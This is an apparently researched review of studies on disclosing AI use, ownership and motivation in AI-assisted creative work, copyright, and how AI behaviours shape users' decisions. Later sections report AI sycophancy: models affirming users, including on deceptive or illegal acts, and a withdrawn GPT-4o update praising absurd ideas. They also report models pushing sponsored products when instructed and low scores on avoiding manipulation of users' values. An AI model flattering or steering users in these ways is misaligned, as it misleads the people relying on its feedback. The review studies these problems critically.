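Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. This makes it harder to defend the loss of trust as a sensible response to how much the AI had done. A client paying for a designer's taste has good reason to care if an AI chose the cover, but not if it corrected a comma in the brief. However, the client may suspect that the designer used AI for more than proofreading.

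#### Why disclosure lowers trust

In a 2026 follow-up, Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, argue that disclosure makes people doubt whether someone is working in a legitimate way. They illustrate this with a human resources manager who tells colleagues that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her colleagues may have three concerns:

- typicality: this is not how people normally choose candidates;
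- commitment: she may be avoiding effort that she owes the team;
- authenticity: the shortlist may not reflect her own judgement.

The researchers first looked for these concerns in written interviews, then tested them in an experiment with a short fictional scenario, which they later repeated. Disclosing AI use lowered people's ratings of typicality, commitment and authenticity, and the lower ratings statistically accounted for the loss of trust. Schilke and Reimann propose that each concern leads to the next. The evidence for that order is weaker than the evidence that disclosure reduces trust, because they varied the disclosure but not the concerns.

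The explanation leaves out competence because disclosing AI use could make someone seem either more or less competent. A colleague might think that a manager is more capable with ChatGPT than without it, or that she needs ChatGPT because she is not very capable.

Effort and sincerity probably matter more for some tasks than for others. The University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* reports that people who used AI for personal messages seemed to care less about the task and what it represented. Practical uses, such as writing a recipe, attracted far less criticism. A designer might therefore lose less trust by admitting to using AI for a delivery schedule than for the idea behind a cover.

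Many of these judgements are about strangers or fictional characters, and their AI use is one of the few things people know about them. A publisher who has worked with a designer for ten years has much better evidence of the designer's commitment, and might react less strongly to learning that the designer used AI.

### How audiences react to AI labels

Manav Raj and colleagues have also found that readers rate creative writing lower when it is labeled as AI-made. The size of the reaction seems to vary with the kind of work. Pew Research Center asked Americans how they would feel if they learned that AI had made something they liked.

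| What they had liked | Would like it less | View would not change |
|---|---|---|
| A news article | 56% | 36% |
| A painting | 49% | 48% |
| A song | 38% | 58% |

These are predictions about hypothetical cases, and people may react differently to a real song. The questions also differed slightly in wording, describing the painting and the song as "made by AI" but the article as written using AI.

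Rating work lower because it is labelled as made with AI is not necessarily a bias. Some readers want a novel to come from someone's experience, so they have a good reason to like it less when they learn that it doesn't. This reason applies less to a product description. Because readers can react to the label, blind ratings like those in the writing-chain study don't show how well the same work would do if it were honestly labelled.

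### The incentive to stay quiet

People who don't mention using AI usually avoid the penalty, because readers don't seem to assume that AI was involved. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) found that people form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI is widely used for writing.

People who don't disclose their AI use risk having someone else reveal it. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the person disclosed it. Schilke calls being exposed "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned".

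Whether concealment pays depends on the chance of getting caught. If disclosure costs an amount of trust D, exposure costs a larger amount E, and the chance of exposure is p, then concealment costs less on average when

p × E < D, or p < D/E.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosing AI use lowers trust by 20 points and being found out hiding it lowers trust by 30. Hiding it then loses less trust on average unless the chance of being found out is above two thirds. For a single cover or slogan, that chance is probably much lower.

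The risk of exposure grows over a long working relationship. If each job has an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance that a client finds out at least once in 20 jobs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A freelancer with many one-off clients therefore has more reason to stay quiet than an in-house designer. The calculation doesn't account for people who disclose because they think it's right, or who stay quiet out of guilt or shame.

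Designers who hide their AI use also make disclosure less attractive for everyone else. If most of them say nothing, clients will keep thinking AI use is unusual, and the few who admit it will stand out. Schilke and Reimann warn that the penalty can fall on people who follow disclosure rules, even when their work is just as good.

Mandatory disclosure of AI use would not remove the trust penalty for any one person, since trust fell when disclosure was mandatory too. But if everyone complied, honest users would no longer lose out to people who hide their AI use, and clients might gradually come to see it as normal. The University of Arizona's *being honest about using ai work makes people trust you less* says it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

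### Do half of adults plan to hide it?

*Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* (Cawley, 2026), an August 2026 article on the technology site TechRadar, is about people who would publish such work without disclosing the AI use. The figure in the title comes from a survey of 7,200 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, the rest of Europe and Latin America. The survey was run by Use.AI, which sells access to several AI models through one interface and so has a commercial interest in making AI use seem normal.

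The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* reports that 46% of respondents were unwilling to reveal that AI had "played a role" in work under their own name. This wording covers far more than work created mainly by AI. The survey is weak evidence about adults in general because Use.AI's press release did not explain how the company chose its respondents or give a margin of error.

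The result doesn't establish a double standard, although both articles present it as one. The 46% of respondents who would hide their own AI use and the 54% who said other people should disclose theirs could be entirely separate groups, because the two shares add up to exactly 100%. Showing a double standard would require knowing what share of respondents gave both answers.

Some people may not mention using AI because they don't think there is anything to disclose. In the same survey, 69% said AI-generated work was their own if they had supplied the instructions and approved the final version, and 74% said so if they had revised it. By that standard, the art director who wrote a prompt, picked one of thirty covers and changed the typeface would be the cover's author, and might see no more reason to mention the AI than the design software.

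## What does AI help do to ownership, motivation and skill?

People can claim a piece of work without feeling that it is theirs. In 2024 Draxler and colleagues named this the AI ghostwriter effect. According to *The convergence paradox*, their experiments showed that writing with AI lowers people's sense of ownership even when they formally claim authorship. That sense returns only as they contribute more to the text. An art director might sign an AI-made cover and still feel less attached to it than to one they drew.

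### Comparing one's own works

*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) measured this difference more broadly. Its three studies, run at the University of Essex, had 651 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, all of whom used AI at least twice a week. Each participant recalled, in random order, one creative work made alone and one made with AI, and rated both on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows average ratings from the first two studies.

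| | Study 1, alone | Study 1, with AI | Study 2, alone | Study 2, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity (feeling like oneself while making it) | 6.14 | 4.95 | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| Connection between the work and the self | 5.77 | 4.45 | 5.43 | 4.15 |
| Positive feelings, such as pride and inspiration | 5.49 | 4.56 | 5.47 | 4.56 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 4.93 | 4.08 | 4.81 | 4.21 |
| Guilt | 1.48 | 2.16 | 1.41 | 1.84 |
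| Shame | 1.55 | 1.99 | 1.40 | 1.66 |
| Disgust | not reported | not reported | 1.29 | 1.57 |

The third study found a similar gap in authenticity, 6.15 against 5.30. People also rated their AI-assisted work as less creative. Guilt, shame and disgust were higher for AI-assisted work but still close to the bottom of the scale.

The main weakness is that participants picked both works from their own past rather than being assigned to use AI. For the work they made alone, someone may remember a story that took a year, and for the AI-assisted one, a party invitation. People probably also use AI more often for projects they care less about. In either case, the AI-assisted work would have felt less personal even if the person had made it without help.

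Carson and colleagues checked whether the two sets of works differed in type or in whether anyone had paid for them. They were broadly similar, except that in the second study 59 people described a craft, hobby or DIY project as their unaided work and only 25 described one as their AI-assisted work. But the party invitation and the year-long story would both count as writing, so the two sets could still have differed in how much the works mattered.

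Participants in the second study also rated how central AI had been to the work. If AI use itself makes work feel less authentic, heavier use should reduce authenticity much more. But the correlation was only −0.13, so AI's role accounted for less than 2% of the variation in authenticity. Carson and colleagues take this as a sign that almost any AI use reduces authenticity. A weak correlation would also be expected if much of the authenticity gap came from which works people remembered.

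Effort explains some of the differences. When the researchers adjusted for how much effort people said each work had taken, the gap in intrinsic motivation disappeared, but the gaps in authenticity, connection and positive feelings remained.

Carson and colleagues chose to use past works because they doubted that anyone would feel much for something made in a short online experiment. That concern is fair, but using past works means the studies cannot show that AI caused the gaps.

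### Does a lack of love explain the gap?

Carson and colleagues argue that AI-assisted work feels less authentic because its makers feel they put less love into it. In their second study, people rated how much each work "contains love". Unaided work averaged 5.60 and AI-assisted work averaged 3.92, the largest difference among the five qualities compared.

The researchers used a mediation analysis to test whether love could explain the gap in authenticity. This method splits a difference into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that doesn't. The average gap in love was 1.68 points, and across participants, each extra point of difference in love went with about 0.4 points more difference in authenticity. Multiplying the two gives about 0.68 points, or 55% of the total authenticity gap of 1.24. When the researchers added effort, quality, uniqueness and expensiveness to the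 analysis, love's share fell to 0.51 points but was still the largest.

"Accounts for" is meant only statistically here. The calculation assumes that love affects authenticity, but the data don't confirm that direction. People might instead decide that a work contains their love because making it felt authentic, and an analysis with the two variables swapped would almost certainly find an indirect effect too. Or both ratings might depend on something the researchers didn't measure, such as how much the project mattered. For example, a novelist who cares deeply about a book will probably say that it contains love and that writing it felt authentic.

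To test this explanation, the third study tried to change how much love people felt and see whether authenticity changed with it. It asked some people to think about the passion behind their unaided work and others to think about its dull, routine parts. The love ratings barely differed, at 5.97 and 5.64, and the difference could be due to chance. At 0.4 points of authenticity per point of love, a gap that small should shift authenticity by only about 0.13 points. The observed difference was 0.09, which could also easily be due to chance, so the experiment neither supports nor undermines the explanation. Carson and colleagues suggest that once people have put love into a work, a short prompt can't change their sense of having done so.

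### Assigning people to use AI

Researchers can avoid the problem of self-chosen works by assigning who uses AI. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), about 270 professionals did two writing tasks suited to their jobs. For the first task, the researchers assigned some to write without AI, some to copy and paste an AI's text, and some to write their own draft and then refine it with AI. Everyone did the second task without AI.

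Copying AI output lowered people's sense of ownership by nearly 20% compared with writing alone, according to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*. It also lowered how meaningful they found the work and how confident they were that they could do it without AI, each by nearly 10%. People who drafted first and then used AI gave ratings close to those of people who wrote alone.

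But copying also made the first task more enjoyable and its result more satisfying, by up to 29%. In the Essex studies, by contrast, people had fewer positive feelings about AI-assisted work. The tasks may explain the difference. Few people love writing a routine work message, so they may be glad to hand it over, whereas the works in the Essex studies were mostly unpaid projects that people had chosen to make. The Essex gap in positive feelings may also have come partly from the choice of works.

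*Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (He, 2026) describes an experiment that varied how much of the work the AI did. 162 Chinese university students had 20 minutes to make a 30-second piece of music on a cyberpunk theme. Half had at least six years of formal music training and half had two years or less. At the lowest level of automation, the AI suggested chords or short continuations and the student wrote the melody and structure. At the middle level, the AI generated motifs, rhythms or phrases for the student to rework. At the highest level, the AI generated the whole piece and the student could make one small edit. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

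| What the AI supplied | Ownership, little training | Ownership, trained | Felt agency, little training | Felt agency, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chords or continuations | 4.92 | 5.23 | 4.96 | 5.18 |
| Motifs, rhythms or phrases | 4.57 | 4.71 | 4.48 | 4.63 |
| The whole piece | 4.03 | 3.82 | 3.92 | 3.45 |

From the lowest level of AI help to the highest, ownership fell by 1.41 points among trained students and 0.89 among the others. Felt agency fell by 1.73 and 1.04 points, respectively. In He's explanation, an AI that composes the whole piece leaves a trained musician's abilities unused but supplies skills a beginner lacks. The trained students were 18 to 24 years old, so the result may not hold for professional composers. They might lose more because their identity depends on the skill, or less because they have other work to be proud of.

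In this experiment, the music students' sense of agency reflected how much control they had. In the trial with professional analysts, the AI agent determined most of the analysis, yet many analysts still felt that the recommendation was their own. The students' limit of one edit was hard to miss, whereas the analysts could change anything and the agent influenced them through its arguments. People may notice a loss of control when software removes their options, but overlook it when they keep all their options and repeatedly choose the one the AI recommends.

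### Why the amount and timing of a contribution matter

He's experiment suggests that a larger contribution preserves ownership partly because people treat effort as a sign that a work is theirs, much as they overvalue furniture they have assembled themselves. Students who put in less effort reported less ownership, and those with less ownership felt less agency. The experiment randomised the AI's role but not effort or ownership, so these links may not be causal, which is also a weakness of the explanation based on love.

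People who can use AI freely tend to contribute less. In *Layer-sensitive cognitive offloading in generative AI-assisted writing* (2026), writers with open access to AI spent about nine minutes less drafting than those with limited access, and took about 43% of their text from AI, compared with 19%. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that heavy users of an LLM rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice.

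The timing of AI help probably matters because a first draft settles what the work is about. An art director who sketches a pale, empty landscape and then asks an AI to improve the lettering has already chosen what distinguishes the cover, while one who starts from thirty AI-generated street scenes can only react to them. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes this happening within a single sentence, when suggestions that appeared as people typed interrupted their search for ideas. Instead of recalling things to say, they began judging whether they agreed with the AI.

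The evidence that timing affects people's sense of ownership is still thin. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the people who drafted first also wrote more of the text than those who copied, so either the order or the amount could have preserved it. Separating the two would take an experiment in which everyone writes the same amount, some before seeing the AI's text and some after.

### Motivation on the next task

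Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, studied what happens when people go back to working alone after using AI. In four studies, more than 3,500 participants wrote things like emails, Facebook posts and performance reviews, with or without AI, and then did a different task unaided. AI improved the first piece of work, but the improvement did not carry over to the second task.

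When people who had used AI moved on to a second task without it, their sense of control rose, but their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. Motivation and boredom stayed about the same among people who had worked alone throughout. These figures come from the researchers' own article, republished as the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*.

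The researchers suggest that AI removes the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most stimulating. A simpler possible explanation is contrast, because writing an email from scratch may feel more tedious just after a machine has written one in seconds. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that people who had copied AI text were 21% less satisfied with their second, unaided piece than people who had written both alone. If contrast is the cause, the effect might fade after an hour or a day, but it could also recur whenever someone switches from a task done with AI to one done without it.

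Motivation can fall even when people don't use AI themselves. In an experiment described by Brookings, an American research institute, participants judged identical slogans more harshly when a label attributed them to AI. They also found the task slightly less meaningful and put noticeably less effort into it. Dislike of the label could therefore explain part of what people report about their own AI-assisted work.

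### Creative performance after the AI is gone

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether using AI affects how creative people are when they later work without it. In the first experiment, 460 people had two minutes per round to think of unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a shoe or a tyre. In the first three rounds, one group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, another saw seven general strategies for finding ideas, and a third had no help. Everyone then played the computer game Snake for a minute and did a fourth round without help.

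In the last round, people who had earlier seen the AI's ideas were about as original as those who had never had help. People who had seen the strategies were less original, and their ideas were more alike. They produced about as many ideas as everyone else, so the strategies didn't simply slow them down. They may have reached similar answers because they applied the same few strategies to every object.

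A second experiment, with 640 people, used puzzles in which one word links three others, such as *book* for *shelf*, *log* and *worm*. Some people received the AI's answer, and others received associated words and encouragement to find the link themselves. On later puzzles without AI, the group given associated words and encouragement scored about 11 percentage points lower than people who had never had help (95% confidence interval: 3 to 19).

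The harm from coaching is surprising, since a coach leaves the person to do the thinking. The coaching in these experiments was crude, though. The AI didn't respond to what a person had tried, and reading its advice used up part of a very short round. The results are a good reason not to assume that guidance protects creativity, but we can't infer much from them about a patient tutor who responds to each attempt.

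A single unaided round a minute after using AI is also weak evidence of lasting effects. There is a longer-running dispute about the study *When ChatGPT Is Gone*, which the blogger birolbaskan summarises in *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?*. Students' creative work improved while they used ChatGPT and returned to normal when they lost it, but their work stayed more alike. The study became famous for a different claim, that anyone who had used ChatGPT for writing or brainstorming in the previous six months may have been permanently harmed. A return to normal performance doesn't support that claim, although the lasting similarity is a reason for concern.

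### Lost skill or missed practice?

The clearest evidence of worse performance after AI use comes from an arithmetic experiment. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask GPT-5 for help, and it had the solutions, but the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems.

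In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of those problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people working alone, including a few who failed an attention check, but only 6 of the 191 with AI, because weak students could pass by copying its answers. This meant the people left in the group without AI were better at fractions to begin with.

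Liu and colleagues recognised this and ran a second experiment with 667 people, using a test taken before anyone had AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the gap in skipping could be due to chance. The harm appears to be real but much smaller than the first experiment suggests.

The lower scores were concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Both groups had done similarly well on the earlier test. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task, particularly since nobody earned more for solving a problem. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same limitation. In its logic-puzzle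 experiment, people who requested AI help did worse afterwards, but struggling people probably had more reason to request it.

These results don't show that people lost a skill they already had. The group without AI spent ten minutes practising fractions, while much of the other group spent that time reading answers, so a gap at the end could mean only that one group had improved more. The distinction hardly matters for a young designer, who won't learn layout without practising it, but it matters a great deal for an experienced one, who can miss an afternoon's practice without forgetting how to do the job.

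There is little evidence about how AI affects experienced people over longer periods. *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review from October 2026, lists studies of AI and creative work that mostly measured people at the end of a task or session. The best-known longer study is medical. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. Changes in patients, workloads or staff could account for some of the drop.

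*PAUSE* (2026) analyzes a larger data set from schoolwork, 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI can solve, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. This pattern is more consistent with students missing practice than with them losing skills they already had.

No comparable study has followed novelists or designers over several years. *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* (Gupta and Shabista, 2026) proposes that long-term AI use may weaken people's ability to come up with ideas, as satellite navigation may weaken their ability to find their way. The paper sets out ways to test this hypothesis.

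### Who loses less, and who gains

In December 2023, Faiella and colleagues asked 273 adults how creative they felt in general and how creative they felt when using AI. People felt considerably less creative with AI, but the gap was smaller among those who trusted it more, and people with more practice using AI creatively felt more confident with it. Dolan (2025) reports in *Do AI tools undermine our sense of creativity?* that people who lacked confidence in their own creativity rarely felt creative with AI, but that many confident people didn't feel creative with it either.

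The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it can't show whether trust makes people feel more creative with AI or good experiences with AI produce both the trust and the feeling. Feeling more creative also isn't clearly a benefit. After the researchers adjusted for general confidence and personality, people who felt more creative with AI had slightly fewer creative achievements for a given level of creative activity.

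Job satisfaction may also matter. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) found that using AI reduced the sense of meaning and ownership among 408 people, but less so among those satisfied with their jobs.

AI also lets some people make things they couldn't have made otherwise. *Beyond prompt engineering* cites research in which composing with AI considerably broadened what music students could make, because software that turns a description into sound lets them work on the concept without first mastering harmony. Without AI, a person who can't write music would usually have no song at all. An ownership rating of 4 out of 7 may therefore be a gain for them, even though a trained composer might give an unaided piece a 6.

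AI can also help without supplying any of the content. In *Artificial intelligence enhances human creativity through real-time evaluative feedback*, de Chantal, Beaty and colleagues (2025) had an AI score people's ideas as they produced them, and report that this made people more creative. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* cites language courses of 8 to 12 weeks in which students who used AI tools became more motivated. Those tools gave learners something to practise with, whereas the AI in Wu and colleagues' experiments took over much of the task.

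### Copyright as a test of control

Copyright depends on how much control a person had over a work, not on whether they feel it is theirs. In a January 2025 report on which works made with AI qualify for protection, the US Copyright Office concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone don't give a person enough control to be the author of the result, however many they write. A prompt conveys an idea, but the system determines how that idea is expressed, and the same prompt can produce quite different images.

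A person can still own the parts they contributed. The Office recognises copyright in a person's own drawing or text if it remains perceptible in the output, in a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated material, and in creative changes to that material. Picking one of several generated images doesn't count as authorship of that image. The art director who wrote a prompt, chose one of thirty covers and asked for a heavier typeface and a colder blue would therefore have a weak claim, especially since US rules have long excluded mere variations in lettering or colour.

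The courts have settled only the extreme case, in which no human is named as the author. In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his AI system as the sole author of an image, because copyright law requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The ruling doesn't determine how much a person must contribute to count as the author. Jason Allen, who won an art competition with an image made in Midjourney, put that question to a federal court in Colorado in 2024. Allen says the image took at least 624 prompts, so he probably felt he had a lot of control over it, but the Copyright Office had refused to register it unless he gave up any claim to the parts that the AI generated.

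The legal test can also overstate how much control people had. Copyright protects expression, not ideas, so an illustrator who asks an AI what to put on a cover and then paints the dark street it suggests is the sole author of the painting. An analyst who chooses the option an agent favors on every decision, but writes the report in their own words, is likewise the sole author of the report.

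## Which AI behaviours and working methods leave the decision with the person?

How the AI behaves and when people bring it into their work both affect whether they decide the main questions themselves or just approve the result.

### Feedback from an AI that agrees too readily

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the case merits. It can reduce a person's control over a decision, even though the AI sides with what the person already prefers. People who ask for feedback usually want to learn something that might change their mind, and they learn little from praise if the AI praises almost everything.

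Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a novelist's draft chapters work and half don't. A demanding editor praises 70% of the chapters that work and 20% of those that don't. The chance that a chapter works, once the editor has praised it, is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 78%.

A sycophantic chatbot praises 95% of the chapters that work and 85% of those that don't. By the same calculation, a chapter it praises has a 53% chance of working, only slightly above the 50% the novelist would have guessed without asking. The chatbot's rare criticism is still worth hearing, since a chapter it criticises has only a 25% chance of working.

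Sycophancy can also spoil a comparison between two options. An art director who writes "I'm leaning towards the illustrated cover, what do you think?" has told the model which answer will please. If the model then argues for the illustration, the art director may take this as a second opinion when it mostly repeats their own.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

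An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two experiments in detail. In the first, 804 people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds.

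On scales from 1 to 7, people who got the sycophantic AI rated themselves as more in the right, by about 2 points in the imagined dispute and about 1 point in the real one. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.45 points in the imagined dispute and 0.49 in the real one. The figures from the real dispute are probably the better guide to ordinary use, because people discussing their own conflicts already knew the background and had a view of it.

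The study compared an AI that affirmed people with one that didn't. Because everyone used AI, the comparison can't show how much the first AI inflated people's confidence or how much the second reduced it.

The sycophantic AI was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view. Flattering feedback on a business plan might leave out customers and competitors in the same way. The experiments covered only personal conflicts, though, and a shop owner eventually gets sales figures that can show whether the praise was deserved.

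People rated the sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality in both experiments, trusted the AI more and said they were more willing to use it again. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this stated willingness. The researchers did not track whether people actually used the AI again.

Those ratings give companies a reason to build sycophantic models, especially if they use customers' ratings in training. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days after users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

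### An AI that knows the user

A model that remembers earlier conversations could give advice that fits the user's own taste, so the user would lose less by deferring to it. But it could also learn more precisely what the user likes to hear.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who talked to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI had no memory of earlier conversations, another's received summaries of them, and a third's received a profile that the researchers had drawn from a long questionnaire.

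Repeated use mattered more than personalisation for how competent, useful and close the AI seemed. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information, and the effects depended on whether the AI drew on memories or on the questionnaire. The researchers randomised personalisation but not exposure, because every group talked to an AI every day. Some of the change over the five days may therefore have come from answering the same questions each evening rather than from the AI.

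After the last session, participants listed alternative uses for a paperclip, with suggestions from an AI. Some suggestions were impossible, and Akbulut and colleagues measured overreliance by counting how many of the impossible ones participants accepted. They led participants to believe that part of a bonus depended on giving plausible answers.

The task gives creative work a partial ground truth. Nobody can say which use for a paperclip is best, but a person who submits one that can't work has plainly followed bad advice. The task can't detect the more common problem of someone submitting a feasible but dull idea because the AI offered it first. The study's main findings are about advice-seeking and disclosure, and they are not evidence that personalisation makes people copy more.

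### An AI that sometimes says nothing

An AI leaves a decision entirely with the person when it gives no advice on it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to this. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised on either all of them or only some. The researchers told the group that got selective advice about this policy. They chose at random which decisions got no advice and kept the quality of the advice the same in both groups, so better advice can't explain any difference.

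The effect depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. Those who saw themselves as experts accepted more of the advice when the AI was selective, while others tended to accept less. The self-described experts also became less receptive as the decisions went on when the AI always advised, even though its advice was always appropriate. Selective advice reduced that decline.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this result to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's view with one's own. When the AI is silent, confident people are spared that effort, but unsure people lose help with a hard problem. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the result, because they randomised the AI's silence but not the effort.

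An AI that stays silent on some decisions leaves those to the person, but it may have more influence on the rest. Suppose an expert accepts the AI's advice on five of ten decisions. If the AI is silent on three, its total influence increases only if the expert accepts its advice on more than five of the other seven, or more than 71%.

A useful system would follow a rule for when to withhold advice instead of withholding it at random. It might check a cover's trim size but offer no view on whether the cover should show a street, because only the trim size can be wrong. Wolczynski and colleagues did not test such a rule, and their participants made financial rather than creative decisions.

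### What the developers promise

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should treat users. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. The company accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should respond differently if they have said they want to improve.

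OpenAI's Model Spec has contained a rule against sycophancy since early 2025. When users ask for a critique of their work, the model should act as a firm sounding board and not just praise the work. The model also may not pursue its own agenda by steering users, for example by leaving out relevant viewpoints.

These principles are harder to apply when a user asks directly which of two covers is better. Refusing to choose is unhelpful and perhaps evasive, but the user may adopt whichever cover the model picks. A model could also follow every rule on honesty and balance and still favour illustrated covers when advising thousands of publishers.

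The evidence on compliance is mixed. OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update it had to withdraw. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models support users' agency, for instance by asking clarifying questions or encouraging learning, and found low to moderate support overall. Anthropic's models had the highest total score but the lowest score on avoiding manipulation of users' values. Those models predate the 2026 constitution, so newer ones may do better.

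*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. It found a severe potential to undermine users' judgement or values in fewer than one in a thousand. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, which matches the experiments on sycophancy. The low rate of severe cases is weak evidence about ordinary deference, because taking an AI's advice on a typeface would not count as severe.

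A model's default behaviour also matters less when a business can override it. In the e-book experiment, models from both companies followed instructions to push sponsored titles. Promoting a product doesn't necessarily break the published rules, since shops do it too, but a user who has read those rules still doesn't know what instructions a particular chatbot has received.

### Questions, suggestions or a rewrite

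Users have more say over how they work with an AI than over how a company trains it. For example, they can let the AI supply ideas or have it ask about their own.

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people in the United Kingdom to find new uses for existing car features, such as cameras and sensors. They randomly assigned people to work alone, to chat freely with GPT-4.1, or to use one of three versions of it with a fixed role:

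- The rewriting version took an idea of up to ten words and developed it, and the person could edit the result.
- The suggesting version offered three alternative ideas and then three ways to develop the one the person had written.
- The questioning version supplied facts about the car part and an analogy from another field, then asked questions to help the person develop an idea.

Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness. The table shows averages. Participants rated ownership from 1 to 7 and mental workload from 0 to 100.

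| Help from the AI | Quality | Diversity | Ownership | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |

Only questions and rewriting reliably improved quality over working alone. Rewriting scored just 0.15 points higher than questions, a gap that could be due to chance. But rewriting produced the most similar ideas and left people with much less sense of ownership than questions did.

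The questions made the task barely more demanding than working alone, with workload scores of 60 and 57 respectively. Rewriting, by contrast, removed much of the effort the task would normally take. In a sample of 20 conversations from each version, 90% of people with the rewriting AI accepted its text without developing it further.

The AI helped by supplying facts as well as asking questions. One participant began with the idea of using a car's cameras for video calls. After the AI pointed out that the cameras also work in low light and infrared, the participant decided to turn the idea into a security system that detects threats. A version that asked questions without supplying facts or analogies might have done worse.

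#### The second experiment

Maier and colleagues repeated the test with 640 people, who invented products for university students that would sell for under £40. Students rated the results. Questions again improved quality compared with working alone (by 0.49 on a scale like Hedges' g), and so did rewriting (0.50). Suggestions made almost no difference (0.04).

The results for diversity changed. Suggestions now led to much more varied ideas than rewriting did, and questions led to somewhat more varied ones. Free chat produced more variety than questions, but the researchers say some of that may have come from people ignoring the task's constraints. Questions therefore seem to raise quality dependably without the sameness of a rewrite, but they aren't always the best way to get variety.

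The study also included a rewriting AI that worked in steps and let the person choose among its versions at each step. People felt less ownership than with a single rewrite, even though the choices should have given them more control. Picking repeatedly from an AI's options may remind people that the options aren't theirs.

Students also rated how likely they were to buy each product. Ideas from the questioning AI averaged 2.51 and those from the stepwise rewriting AI 2.50, compared with 2.34 for ideas from people who worked alone. Ideas from the single rewrite averaged 2.24 despite their high marks for quality, so an AI can evidently make a description more impressive without making people more likely to buy the product.

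### Developing ideas together over time

Maier's participants used the AI once. Yeun Joon Kim, Luna Luan and Jing Zhou studied whether people and generative AI become more creative together over repeated sessions. Repetition alone did not improve joint creativity. It improved only when the researchers guided people to exchange feedback with the AI and refine ideas together, not just ask it for more ideas.

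Practice may not make people better at working with a chatbot the way it usually does with a colleague. A person who asks for ten ideas and takes the best one gets an acceptable result every time, and has little reason to try anything else. A short instruction seems to break that habit. Pairs of a person and a chatbot improved with this guidance, but the result doesn't show that the people themselves became more creative or made more of the decisions.

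Guidance also has to give the person something to do. In Maier's study, people using the AI that made suggestions reported nearly as much mental effort as those using the one that asked questions, but they mostly added details the AI had already proposed.

### Settling the AI's assumptions first

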